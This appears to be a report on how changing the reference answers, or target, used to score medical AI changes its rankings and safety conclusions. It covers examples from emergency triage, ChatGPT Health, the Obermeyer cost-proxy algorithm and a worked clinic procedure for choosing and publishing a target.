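A rough 95% interval around Claude's 0.31 is −0.11 to 0.73. Repeating the test on the same 20 pairs wouldn't narrow it much, because most of the uncertainty comes from which pairs are in the test. Before the examples, Claude's lead over GPT-4o with the new target was 0.06, which is less than one pair in 20. The order by concordance stayed the same, but another 20 pairs could easily have produced a different order.

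### A target that copies one of the competitors

Later studies have measured the effect of changing the target with far more data, although none of those below uses triage decisions. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, the closest in design, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) used customer-service texts in six languages in which two annotators, A and B, had independently marked personal information such as names and phone numbers. They treated each annotator's marks as a system's output and scored both sets against two answer keys, one supplied with the benchmark and the other from experts who had marked 2,628 of the texts afresh.

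| Answer key | Annotator A | Annotator B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered with the benchmark | 91.62 | 88.79 | 2.83 |
| Expert re-annotation | 86.67 | 86.79 | −0.12 |

The scores are F1, which combines the share of the annotator's marks that were right with the share of the right marks that the annotator found. A's lead fell by 2.95 points (95% interval 1.97 to 3.87). With the experts' key, the two were practically tied.

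A default setting in the software caused this. When the annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the software kept A's version 98.7% of the time, so the delivered key was partly a copy of A's work. A clinic could make the same mistake by settling ties on a panel in favour of whichever doctor answered first, since any model whose answers resembled that doctor's would then score higher.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the effect would remain with a neutral rule. On the 135 texts where the delivered key copied neither annotator, A's lead disappeared, but the interval ran from about −4.5 to 4.5. The effect might also be different for model outputs than for two people who had followed the same guidelines.

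### When the order survives

Changing the target can reverse many individual answers without changing the models' ranking. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the choices that crowdworkers and screened experts had made between replies from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. In the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups' choices still ranked the six models in the same order.

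Jha then calculated how much of this was luck. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart. They had a 38% chance of swapping places but didn't. The chance that at least one model would move grows quickly as more models crowd into the same range:

| Models in the ranking | Chance that at least one moves |
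|---|---|
| 6 | 28% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

Resampling the real comparisons also gave 28% for six models. The other two figures are based on the assumptions that the models are evenly spaced and that their scores shift independently, which Jha had only six models to check. Still, an unchanged ranking of three or six models is weak evidence that the choice of judges doesn't matter.

A rule for breaking ties can matter more than the choice of judges. The two experts disagreed on about half of all comparisons, so Jha tried five ways of handling split votes. Four left the ranking unchanged. The fifth favored a win for the first reply over a tie, and a tie over a win for the second reply, and it changed the rank of four of the six models. Jha attributes this to the second reply winning much more often than the first in the data.

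Rankings can change even when all the votes stay the same. In the earlier example, five doctors voted on six pairs. They were unanimous on pair 1, split four to one on pairs 2 to 4, and three to two on pairs 5 and 6. Suppose model X sides with the minority on pairs 5 and 6, while model Y does so only on pair 2.

| | Score against the majority vote | Score by share of doctors who agree |
|---|---|---|
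| Model X | 4 of 6 | 4.2 of 6 |
| Model Y | 5 of 6 | 4.0 of 6 |

Y wins if the target is the majority vote, but X wins if each choice is scored by the share of doctors who agree with it, because X never made a choice that four of the five doctors rejected.

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* made a similar switch, replacing yes-or-no labels with the raters' average for skin images rated by students and chest X-rays rated by experts. On several tasks, a different model then ranked first. When the researchers resampled the annotations, the rankings based on averages were more stable, probably because one changed vote moves an average slightly but can reverse a majority.

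### Designing a sensitivity test

A sensitivity test measures how far the results depend on the choice of target. An evaluator should save each model's answers from several runs and score the same answers against every target. This removes the noise that came from having Kohane's models judge the pairs again. To test whether developers can steer a model to each target, the evaluator needs new runs with examples from that target.

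The alternative targets should be ones that somebody might reasonably adopt, such as a second clinician's choices, a panel's majority vote or a written rule. Few clinics would put every patient with eye pain ahead of people with heart failure. Retesting the first clinician would give a useful baseline by showing how much the ranking changes when the same person answers again. Harvard Magazine reports that the Human Values Project aims to compare models with the decisions of different communities, including in rural India and in Chinese and American cities. Those decisions could supply targets that reflect real differences between communities.

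For every alternative, the evaluator should report the share of answers that changed and where the changes fell. The share may be large even when two panels come from the same group of doctors. Suppose 60% of the doctors in a region would see patient 1 first. A random panel of five would still have a majority for patient 2 with probability 0.317, so two such panels would disagree with probability:

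2 × 0.317 × 0.683 ≈ 0.43

If 40 of 200 pairs are this close, a new panel would reverse about 17 answers, or nearly 9% of the target.

Evaluators should therefore report results for close pairs separately from results for clear ones. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists. Three other radiologists matched the majority label 95% of the time when at least four of the five agreed, but only 63% of the time when the five split three to two. In spotting medical devices, the three radiologists beat two leading models by over 22 points on the clear cases, but four models scored slightly higher than the radiologists on the split cases. If two models change order only on close pairs, the cause may be the choice of panel or a difference in values. If they change order on clear pairs, the evaluator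 should first look for a mistake in one of the targets.

The test also needs enough cases. In the first example, A led B by 4 percentage points on 200 pairs, and they disagreed with each other on 30% of the pairs. The standard error of that lead is:

SE = √((0.30 − 0.04²) / 200) ≈ 0.039

A's lead is about as large as its standard error, so the clinic had little reason to be confident in A even before it revised the target. The clinic would need about 750 pairs for the same lead to be twice its standard error.

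To estimate the uncertainty in a ranking, the evaluator can resample pairs from the test set with replacement, recompute all the scores, and repeat this a few thousand times. The evaluator then reports how often each model comes first under each target. To find out whether the target affects a comparison, Kulshreshtha and colleagues calculated the difference between A's leads under the two targets within each sample and put an interval on that difference. Checking whether A's lead is significant under one target but not the other isn't enough, because the two leads may still be nearly the same.

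The evaluator can resample the doctors as well. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, define ranking stability as the average correlation between the ranking from all the judges and the rankings from random subsets of them:

stability = average of τ(ranking from all judges, ranking from a subset)

τ is Kendall's τ, the measure Chandak and colleagues used to show that most models kept their order when the dilemmas were re-tagged. A stability of 1 means that leaving out judges never changes the order. Majority-vote rankings were unstable on a set of chatbot replies where the judges were unanimous only 16.6% of the time, and perfectly stable on a set of abusive conversations where they were unanimous 78.4% of the time. But the first set covered six systems and the second only two, so disagreement among judges may not fully explain the difference in stability.

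Finally, the evaluator can report how few changes would replace the leader. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) does this for rankings based on people's votes between models. It calls a ranking robust at a given level if removing that fraction of the votes cannot change the top models, whichever votes are removed. Finding the most influential votes takes an approximate search, but with a two-option target the evaluator only has to count reversed answers. Four reversals erase a lead of 8 pairs and five put the rival ahead, provided the leader matched the original answers and the rival missed them. A clinic can then ask whether its doctors would stand by those five answers.

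## What happened when medical AI was trained or judged against a different target?

Kohane's eye-pain rule was an invented change to a test of 20 pairs. Researchers have also changed the target for medical systems that hospitals or the public already use, and this changed their conclusions about who needs care or how safe a system is. Some of these changes corrected a measurable mistake, while others mainly replaced one judgement about what matters with another.

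### Predicting costs instead of illness

Many US health systems use software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial program at a large academic hospital. The study compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their health records. The hospital automatically put anyone who scored in the top 3% forward for extra help.

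The program didn't use race, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Measurements such as blood pressure and HbA1c also showed more severe disease in the Black patients.

The program's developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an evaluator who checked it against its own target would have found little wrong.

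Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the hospital's data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. In a separate simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the original program's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of the automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

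The program's manufacturer found the same bias in the records of about 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. New York State regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the program, to show that the program didn't discriminate or to stop using it. A US federal rule from 2024 requires healthcare providers and insurers that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by such tools.

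The study is strong evidence that cost is a poor measure of illness. Recorded diagnoses are imperfect too, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed diseases. Neither target identifies the patients who would benefit most from a dedicated nurse. A hospital that ran the scheme mainly to save money could still defend a cost target, although preventable costs would suit that purpose better than total costs.

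### Predicting pain instead of X-ray grades

Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 by how damaged the joint looks on an X-ray. Black patients tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from causes outside the knee, or from something inside it that the grade doesn't capture.

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested the second explanation in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. They used X-rays and pain questionnaires from 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running US study. They trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray, then tested it on patients it had not seen.

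The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's scores accounted for 43%. The standard grade therefore left out information in the X-rays that was related to the extra pain. Surgeons consider the grade when deciding who should get a new knee. If they used the network's score instead, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%.

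In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) later trained networks on the same X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The networks did better than chance, although a knee can't plausibly reveal either habit. They had probably picked up clues such as which clinic took the image. This doesn't show that the pain network relied on such clues, but it makes testing at new hospitals more important.

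Changing the target from radiologists' grades to patients' reports also changed whose judgement counted. Patients are the obvious authority if the aim is to explain pain. That doesn't settle whether the extra patients should have surgery, because a trial would first have to show that a new knee relieves their pain.

### Combining dermatologists' diagnoses

For skin conditions, researchers can change the target without consulting more people. Dermatologists looking at a photograph often rank several possible diagnoses by likelihood, and an evaluator then has to combine several of these rankings into one correct answer.

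Suppose two dermatologists list eczema first and psoriasis second, and a third lists only psoriasis. If only first choices count, eczema wins by two votes to one. Now suppose each dermatologist has one vote to divide, and gives a second choice half as much as a first choice:

- eczema: 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33
- psoriasis: 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 1.67

Psoriasis wins, so a model that answered "eczema" would go from right to wrong without any dermatologist changing their mind.

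Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, using photographs that several dermatologists had labelled with ranked lists of possible conditions. The usual method combines the lists and keeps only the top condition. Stutz and colleagues instead generated many sets of probabilities that were plausible given the lists, scored each model against all of them and averaged the results.

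A large share of the cases had no clear top condition. The models looked more accurate under the usual method than under the new one, and measured accuracy could change by several percentage points. The result also depends on how reliable the evaluator assumes the dermatologists are, and their lists alone can't establish that. A biopsy could settle some of these cases, much as patients' discharge or death provided a check on the intensive care consultants' labels.

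### Emergency triage against physicians, nurses and admissions

Studies of language models in emergency triage have used different targets. The largest, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models from 2025 on the records of 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The target was the urgency level that one of 25 emergency physicians had assigned to each patient on arrival, using the five-level Emergency Severity Index.

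The researchers measured agreement with a weighted κ, which penalises a miss by two levels four times as much as a miss by one. They also asked each model whether the patient needed admission and compared its answer with the physicians' decision. The table shows results for four of the seven models.

| Model | Agreement on urgency (weighted κ) | Agreement on admission (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | about 0.37 |
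| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | about 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | about 0.46 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | below 0.10 |

DeepSeek led on urgency and Claude led on admission. Both leads held up when Nedos and colleagues compared the top three models on the same patients. (The paper's abstract gives Claude the same urgency score as DeepSeek, which conflicts with its results section.)

This comes close to scoring one system against two targets, but each model gave a separate answer for each target, so Claude may have been better at the second task. Admission also isn't an independent outcome, because physicians decide it. If they sent home a patient who collapsed the next day, a model that had agreed with them would still count as right, and the study didn't follow patients after their visit.

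Nurses do most triage in many hospitals, so their decisions are a common target too. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used 1,057 recorded conversations between nurses and patients at three South Korean hospitals. The models read the transcripts and chose level 3, 4 or 5 on the Korean scale, and the researchers counted level 3 as urgent. They excluded the two most critical levels because asking those patients for consent could have delayed treatment.

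Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate, at 73.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.0%. But the nurses had rated 72.0% of the patients as urgent, so a program that called everyone urgent would have been as accurate as Pro. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 73.4% with a second prompt, which gave an example of each level and told the models to avoid under-triage when in doubt.

The researchers also estimated the nurses' error rate. Two emergency physicians reviewed 50 of the cases without seeing the nurses' ratings, and a third settled their disagreements. The physicians agreed with the nurses on 46 cases and chose a more urgent level for the other four.

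The study didn't rescore the models against the physicians, but a rough calculation shows what could happen. Suppose all four disagreements concerned patients whom the nurses had called non-urgent and the physicians called urgent. At the same rate, about 85 of the 1,057 answers would change. Flash had called 88.9% of the nurses' non-urgent patients non-urgent, and Pro only 23.3%. If they had treated these 85 patients like the rest of that group, the scores would be:

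| Model | Against nurses | After correcting 85 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | about 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | about 76% |

Pro would lead by about 8 points instead of trailing by 2. The true figures could be quite different, because four disagreements in 50 are compatible with an error rate from about 2% to 19%. Some of those disagreements also may not have been about whether a case was urgent or non-urgent. But the nurses' mistakes all went in one direction, so correcting them would favour models that tend to rate cases as urgent.

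*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same methods on three sets of cases, each with a different kind of label. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o's agreement (weighted κ) was 0.562 with nurses' initial ratings at a US hospital, 0.599 with an expert panel's later ratings of Korean patients, and 0.923 with the answers in the official handbook for the Emergency Severity Index.

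The handbook cases are teaching examples with full descriptions, while the hospital records were often incomplete, and GPT-4o may have seen the handbook in training. The results therefore don't establish that GPT-4o follows the official rules well and the nurses don't. When the researchers showed GPT-4o 40 similar past patients with their ratings, its agreement with the US nurses rose to 0.654. The examples may have taught it how that hospital applies the scale, including any habits that depart from the handbook.

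Comparisons between studies are also hard to interpret. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* reports a κ of 0.78 between ChatGPT and emergency physicians, far higher than for any model in the Thessaloniki study, but it used the Canadian scale and different patients. None of these studies reports comparing the same urgency ratings with both nurses' and physicians' ratings, or with either group's ratings and patient outcomes, so the differences between their results can't be attributed to the target alone.

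### Who decided that ChatGPT Health missed emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested whether it sent people to the right level of care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reported that it recommended too low a level of care in 51.6% of emergencies, and the finding drew wide attention.

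The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played down or exaggerated the problem, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, or 960 answers. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

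- **A:** monitor at home
- **B:** see a doctor in the next few weeks
- **C:** see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- **D:** go to the emergency department now

Three physicians who co-wrote the paper set the correct answers. One of them first collected the relevant clinical guidelines, and all three then rated the cases independently. They agreed very closely (Fleiss' κ = 0.90). Half the cases had one correct letter, and the other half had two neighbouring letters that both counted as correct. The high κ shows that the three read the guidelines the same way, but physicians who hadn't worked together or used the same collection of guidelines might have agreed less.

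Only four of the 60 cases had D as their single correct answer, and they covered two conditions. One was a worsening asthma attack, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* breaks down the answers:

| Emergency | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
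| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 (51.6%) |

In *Peer Review File* (2026), one of the journal's reviewers asked for more detail on this small group. The researchers responded by testing four classic emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. The reviewer then said that the system seemed to handle emergencies better than the paper had first suggested, and that the 960 answers were a weaker test than they appeared, since most of the variations made little difference.

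Every under-triaged emergency had received a C. This makes it possible to rescore the same recorded answers against other targets:

| Target or set of cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| As published | 33 of 64 (51.6%) |
| C also accepted for asthma with symptoms only | 18 of 64 (28.1%) |
| C also accepted for both asthma cases | 5 of 64 (7.8%) |
| Published answers, with the four classic emergencies added | 33 of 192 (17.2%) |

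The headline result therefore depends heavily on whether the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department. He was 36, had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used his inhaler four times with only partial relief, but he could still speak in full sentences. In the version with measurements, his blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which Ramaswamy and colleagues treat as a sign that his breathing was starting to fail. The symptoms-only version left out that measurement but kept D as the correct answer.

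### What happened when others repeated the test

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the basic variant of each case and couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region. They also rewrote the cases as messages a patient might send, and had a physician check that the facts and the urgency stayed the same.

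The table covers the same four emergencies.

| Case and form of answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter required | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer in free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's message, answer in free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's message, one letter required | 20.8% |

Two of the six models being tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, converted all the free-text answers into letters. They scored every under-triaged answer to the patient's messages as a C, which means "within 24 to 48 hours". But for the symptoms-only cases the advice was usually to be seen the same day, and for ketoacidosis to go to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone test was high. The scale has no letter for "today", so the two models had to choose between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". The format may also have changed the advice itself, since each row comes from a fresh set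 of answers.

Free text didn't always lower the scores. In an earlier experiment with differently worded cases, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro about an asthma attack 25 times in each format. The model never chose the letter for emergency care when it had to answer with a letter, but it recommended emergency care every time in free text.

The physician who audited the scoring also disagreed with some of the answers marked correct, including D for the asthma cases. The physician's own choice fell within the accepted range for only six of 15 contested responses. One physician's view of a small, deliberately difficult sample isn't enough to show that the guidelines are wrong, but it does show that a competent doctor can disagree with answers on which the original three closely agreed.

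The repetition supports part of the original finding. With the original prompt, the six models chose D in all 12 answers about the asthma patient with measurements, while ChatGPT Health chose C for the same basic variant and most other variants. The raised carbon dioxide apparently led the other models to choose D, so this looks like a real weakness in ChatGPT Health. Without the measurements, the six models chose D in only 4 of 12 answers. Either they share ChatGPT Health's weakness or the answer marked correct for that version is too strict, and the number of models that agree can't show which.

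Other responses accepted the original labels. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, called the result a clear risk to patients and advised people not to use public chatbots for triage. Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, reused ChatGPT Health's recorded answers to the basic variants, with the classic emergencies and extra psychiatric cases included. ChatGPT Health was right on 84.6% of the 78 cases and under-triaged 5.1%. This is consistent with the 51.6% figure for emergencies because the 5.1% is a share of all cases.

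Marimuthu and colleagues also had a small language model check whether each explanation stuck to facts in the patient's message. ChatGPT Health, the most accurate of the five models, came last, with 30.8% of its explanations passing, while the least accurate, DeepSeek-R1 7B, came first with 55.1%. The check was so strict that it could count even a reasonable inference as an invention, so these figures don't show that most of ChatGPT Health's explanations were misleading.

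### OpenEvidence made different mistakes

OpenEvidence is a service for physicians that searches the medical literature before it answers. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it the same 960 prompts and scored it against the same benchmark. Two of the researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study.

| Cases with one correct letter | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
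|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| Home-care cases over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| Correct, among answers that gave a level | 66.2% | 71.3% |
| Correct, counting refusals as wrong | 66.2% | about 66.7% |

The last row is calculated from the published figures. Of the 480 cases with one correct level, OpenEvidence declined to choose a level in 31 and was right in about 320. ChatGPT Health answered every case and was right in 318. An evaluator who treated refusals as errors and weighted all errors equally would rate the two systems about equally.

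OpenEvidence and ChatGPT Health differed in which patients they failed. OpenEvidence under-triaged 8 of the 64 emergency presentations, while ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33. All of OpenEvidence's refusals concerned patients described by symptoms alone who needed only home care or a routine appointment. Most people would prefer OpenEvidence's mistakes, as the paper's title implies, but that preference depends on judging that missing an emergency is much worse than sending a healthy person to a doctor. The comparison also relies on the disputed asthma answers.

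### Which of these disputes could an outcome settle?

Better evidence could resolve part of each dispute, but the part it leaves open varies.

| Change in the target | What an outcome could show | What people would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| From costs to chronic conditions | Which patients are sicker | Whether extra help should go to the sickest or to those it would help most |
| From X-ray grades to reported pain | Whether surgery relieves the pain of newly eligible patients | How much relief justifies the risks |
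| From one way of combining skin diagnoses to another | Which diagnosis is right, where a test exists | How much worse it is to miss a dangerous condition than a mild one |
| From nurses' to physicians' urgency levels | Who got worse while waiting | How much longer others may wait so that fewer urgent patients do |
| From D to "C or D" for asthma | How often such patients get worse before a doctor sees them | What level of risk justifies an emergency visit |
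| From counting errors equally to penalising missed emergencies more | How much harm each kind of error causes | How to weigh that harm against unnecessary visits and refusals |

The case for changing the target is clearest in the first row. The program used cost as a proxy for medical need, and patients' records showed that it was a poor one. Anyone who wanted the program to find the sickest patients had reason to reject cost as the target, whatever their other values.

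The asthma case is harder because it combines a forecast with a value judgement. Suppose a fraction *p* of such patients would come to serious harm that an immediate emergency visit would have prevented. If one such harm is as bad as *N* unnecessary emergency visits, D is the better answer when:

*p* > 1/*N*

If a large study found that *p* was 1%, a physician who thought one serious harm was as bad as 200 unnecessary visits would choose D, because 1% is more than 1/200. A physician who put the figure at 50 would choose C.

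## How should a target be chosen, recorded and revised?

Three physicians decided which answers counted as correct in the asthma cases used to test ChatGPT Health, and other clinicians disputed those answers only after the headline results came out. An organisation that plans to use an AI can have that argument before anyone has a score to defend.

Take a primary care clinic that wants an AI to order its appointment queue. Such queues led to Kohane's study in the first place. Kohane credits it to a visit from Noa Dagan, who was working on queues of patients and had found it hard to say what the ordering should achieve, because clinicians saw the underlying values differently. The clinic here has ten free appointments tomorrow and 30 patients who want one, including the 58-year-old with osteoporosis and the 72-year-old with diabetes. (The clinic and its numbers are invented.)

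Nobody appears to have tested the procedure below as a whole, and several of its steps are the author's inference.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Find the pairs that have a right answer and make them fixed requirements | Inference |
| 2. Decide who has authority over the rest and who is affected | Inference, though several experts want patients to take part |
| 3. Collect judgements from several people, some of them twice | Chandak and colleagues for the panel, Fahed and colleagues for the repeats |
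| 4. Merge the judgements, keep several targets or refer the case to a person | Inference, though Kohane favours human help with hard cases |
| 5. Fix and publish the target before testing | Inference, with a partial parallel in EU law |
| 6. Report results against rival targets | Kohane |
| 7. Set a date and grounds for revision | Kohane for repeated evaluation; the date and grounds are inference |

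### Pairs with a right answer

The clinic takes 150 pairs of patients from last year's requests. Two doctors separately mark each pair as having one right answer or as open to dispute, and give a reason.

Kohane had a person mark his pairs of patients as easy or hard, but an easy pair doesn't always have a right answer. A doctor who always puts younger patients first would find most pairs easy. A stricter test for a right answer is whether one patient has the stronger claim on every consideration that anyone at the clinic accepts. Chandak and colleagues used this test in reverse to build their dilemmas, excluding any case in which one option was better across all the values.

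Suppose 90 pairs pass the test and 60 remain open to dispute. The clinic scores the 90 separately, as pass or fail. Otherwise a model could make up for a dangerous mistake by matching the doctors on a few of the other 60. The clinic also lists changes that must never alter an answer, such as swapping the two patients' positions on the page or adding a note that one of them has phoned four times.

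A perfect score on 90 pairs is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a model makes no mistakes on *n* pairs, the upper 95% limit on its true failure rate is roughly:

3 / *n* = 3 / 90 ≈ 3.3%

The clinic would need about 300 clear pairs without a failure to rule out a rate above 1%.

### Who decides and who waits

A badly ordered triage queue harms patients. Dave deBronkart, a patient advocate, told a meeting convened by Kohane that patients should take an active part in designing medical AI, according to Newswise's *Raising the Bar for Medical AI*. Kohane wants future studies to collect triage choices from several parties, including patients, and expects those parties to disagree.

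The clinic's governing board still has to make the final decision, as it has to answer for the queue when a patient complains. A panel of seven advises the board: four doctors, the nurse who takes the calls and two patients. The insurer can submit evidence about costs but has no vote. One of the patients should be someone who struggles to get through by phone, since people who have given up calling don't appear in last year's requests.

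The panel should also ask whether the clinic has to choose at all. Chandak and colleagues wrote their dilemmas to leave no obvious third option, and they acknowledge that this excludes consultation, negotiation and other alternatives. A clinic often has such alternatives. If a diabetes nurse can phone the 72-year-old tomorrow and review his insulin, the 58-year-old can have the appointment, which may settle the dispute.

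### Seven people and sixty pairs

The panel members judge the 60 disputed pairs alone and in writing, so that nobody hears another member's opinion before answering. Kohane quotes a rule from Thomas Percival's *Medical Ethics* (1803) that the senior physician in a consultation should sum up only after everyone else has given an opinion. Percival had the doctors speak in turn, so the later speakers still heard the earlier ones. The 25 physicians on Chandak's panel answered online and couldn't see one another's choices.

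Those physicians each spent about an hour on 50 cases, or 72 seconds per case. At that pace, 60 pairs would take each member 72 minutes, and repeating 15 of them a month later would take another 18. The total of 90 minutes per member is modest for a rule that will order the queue every day.

For each pair of patients, doctors mark on a form which one the clinic *should* see first, or choose "either". For a few pairs, they also mark which one they *would* see first. If a doctor would first see the patient who keeps calling but thinks the clinic shouldn't, the panel treats that choice as a habit and leaves it out of the target.

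### Merge, choose or refer

Suppose the answers fall into three groups.

| Panel's answers | Pairs | What the clinic does |
|---|---|---|
| At least six of the seven agree | 33 | Adopts their answer |
| Members divide between urgency and years to gain | 15 | Asks the board to choose a principle |
| Members divide without a pattern, or change their own answers | 12 | Refers similar cases to a doctor |

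The 58-year-old and the 72-year-old are one of the 15 pairs on which the panel disagrees on principle. The board decides that urgency comes first, so the 72-year-old gets the appointment if a call from the nurse can't replace it. The clinic can't order one queue by two principles, but it keeps the answers based on years to gain as a rival target for testing.

Referral is harder to put into practice, because the panel hasn't voted on future patients' cases and the model may not reliably identify which ones are contested. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) fine-tuned language models on a small set of human decisions about kidney allocation. The models moved closer to the population's choices and expressed indecision more often, but their uncertainty still didn't match people's. The clinic therefore needs referral conditions that staff can check in the record, for example that both patients have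 left hospital within the past month.

It also has to limit the number of referrals. Thirty patients form 435 pairs, and if 8% of them need a doctor's decision (12 of the 150 sampled pairs did), that makes about 35 referrals a day. Few of these affect who gets an appointment, because the order among the top few or bottom few patients doesn't change who is seen tomorrow. A doctor who reviewed only the patients in places 8 to 13 would read six records. Kohane's results support dividing the work this way, since the models matched him better on easy pairs than on hard ones.

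### What goes in the record

Before anyone tests a model, the board approves and publishes a record containing:

- the fixed requirements and the decisions that the target covers
- who judged the pairs, when, and with what instructions
- how the clinic combined the answers, and how often members repeated their own
- the conditions for referring a case to a doctor
- the rule for turning pairwise choices into a queue, such as counting how many of the other 29 patients each one would go ahead of
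- who approved the target and who paid for the work

The record should state who funded the study, because readers will want to know who had an interest in the result. Chandak and colleagues disclose that OpenAI paid for part of their study, in which an OpenAI model was one of the four models that fell outside the physicians' range.

If the clinic published all 60 pairs with their answers, developers could train on them. The clinic can instead publish the principles with a dozen extra examples and keep the test answers secret. To prove later that nobody changed the answers, it can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered an answer.

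The record should state narrowly which decisions the target covers. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, GPT-5.2 rated the aggressiveness of its own default advice 4 out of 5 in a heart case but 3 in a cancer case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated its own 2 in both. One case per field is very weak evidence, and the models were rating themselves. Still, a target for routine appointments gives little assurance about how a model would rank patients for surgery.

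Such a record, which sets out how the clinic wants a product to behave, would complement the value labels that Kohane and others have proposed. University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* says these labels would reveal the values and priorities built into a tool. A clinic could learn from them how a finished product tends to behave.

### Testing two models

Kohane argues that evaluators must compare decisions with several standards because no single gold standard exists. The clinic tests two models on the 48 disputed pairs that it didn't refer to a doctor.

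| | 33 agreed pairs | 15 pairs decided by the board | Score against the board's target | Score against the rival target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 28 | 12 | 40 of 48 (83%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| Model B | 29 | 6 | 35 of 48 (73%) | 38 of 48 (79%) |

The rival target reverses the board's answer on the 15 pairs, so model A matches that target on 3 of them and model B on 9. Model A suits this clinic better because the board chose urgency. But the models are nearly equal where the panel agreed, so A's advantage depends on those 15 pairs. The clinic should collect more pairs on which the panel disagrees before it signs a contract.

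### When to revise

Kohane recommends continuous evaluation because models respond unpredictably to changes in the alignment process and the gold standard. The clinic schedules a review in 12 months and lists grounds for an earlier one: a new treatment that changes how much a delay matters, a change in the law, an upheld complaint, or a retest in which panel members change their answers.

A model update is a reason to repeat the test, but not to revise the target. Chandak and colleagues likewise treat their results as specific to each model version. A poor score isn't a reason to revise the target either, because a clinic that adjusted its target whenever its model did badly would eventually be measuring the model against itself. When the board revises the target, it should score the current model against both the old and new versions, so that nobody mistakes the effect of the new target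 for a change in the model.

### The Human Values Project

A small clinic may struggle to find a panel, and the panel's seven members can't tell the clinic how people elsewhere would choose. Kohane has proposed the Human Values Project to collect such judgements internationally. Its main component, the Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, would record the decisions that lay people and professionals make, and the ones they think they should make, across many clinical settings. According to Mount Sinai, the project also aims to measure how AI models respond to ethical dilemmas by default and how far developers can align them.

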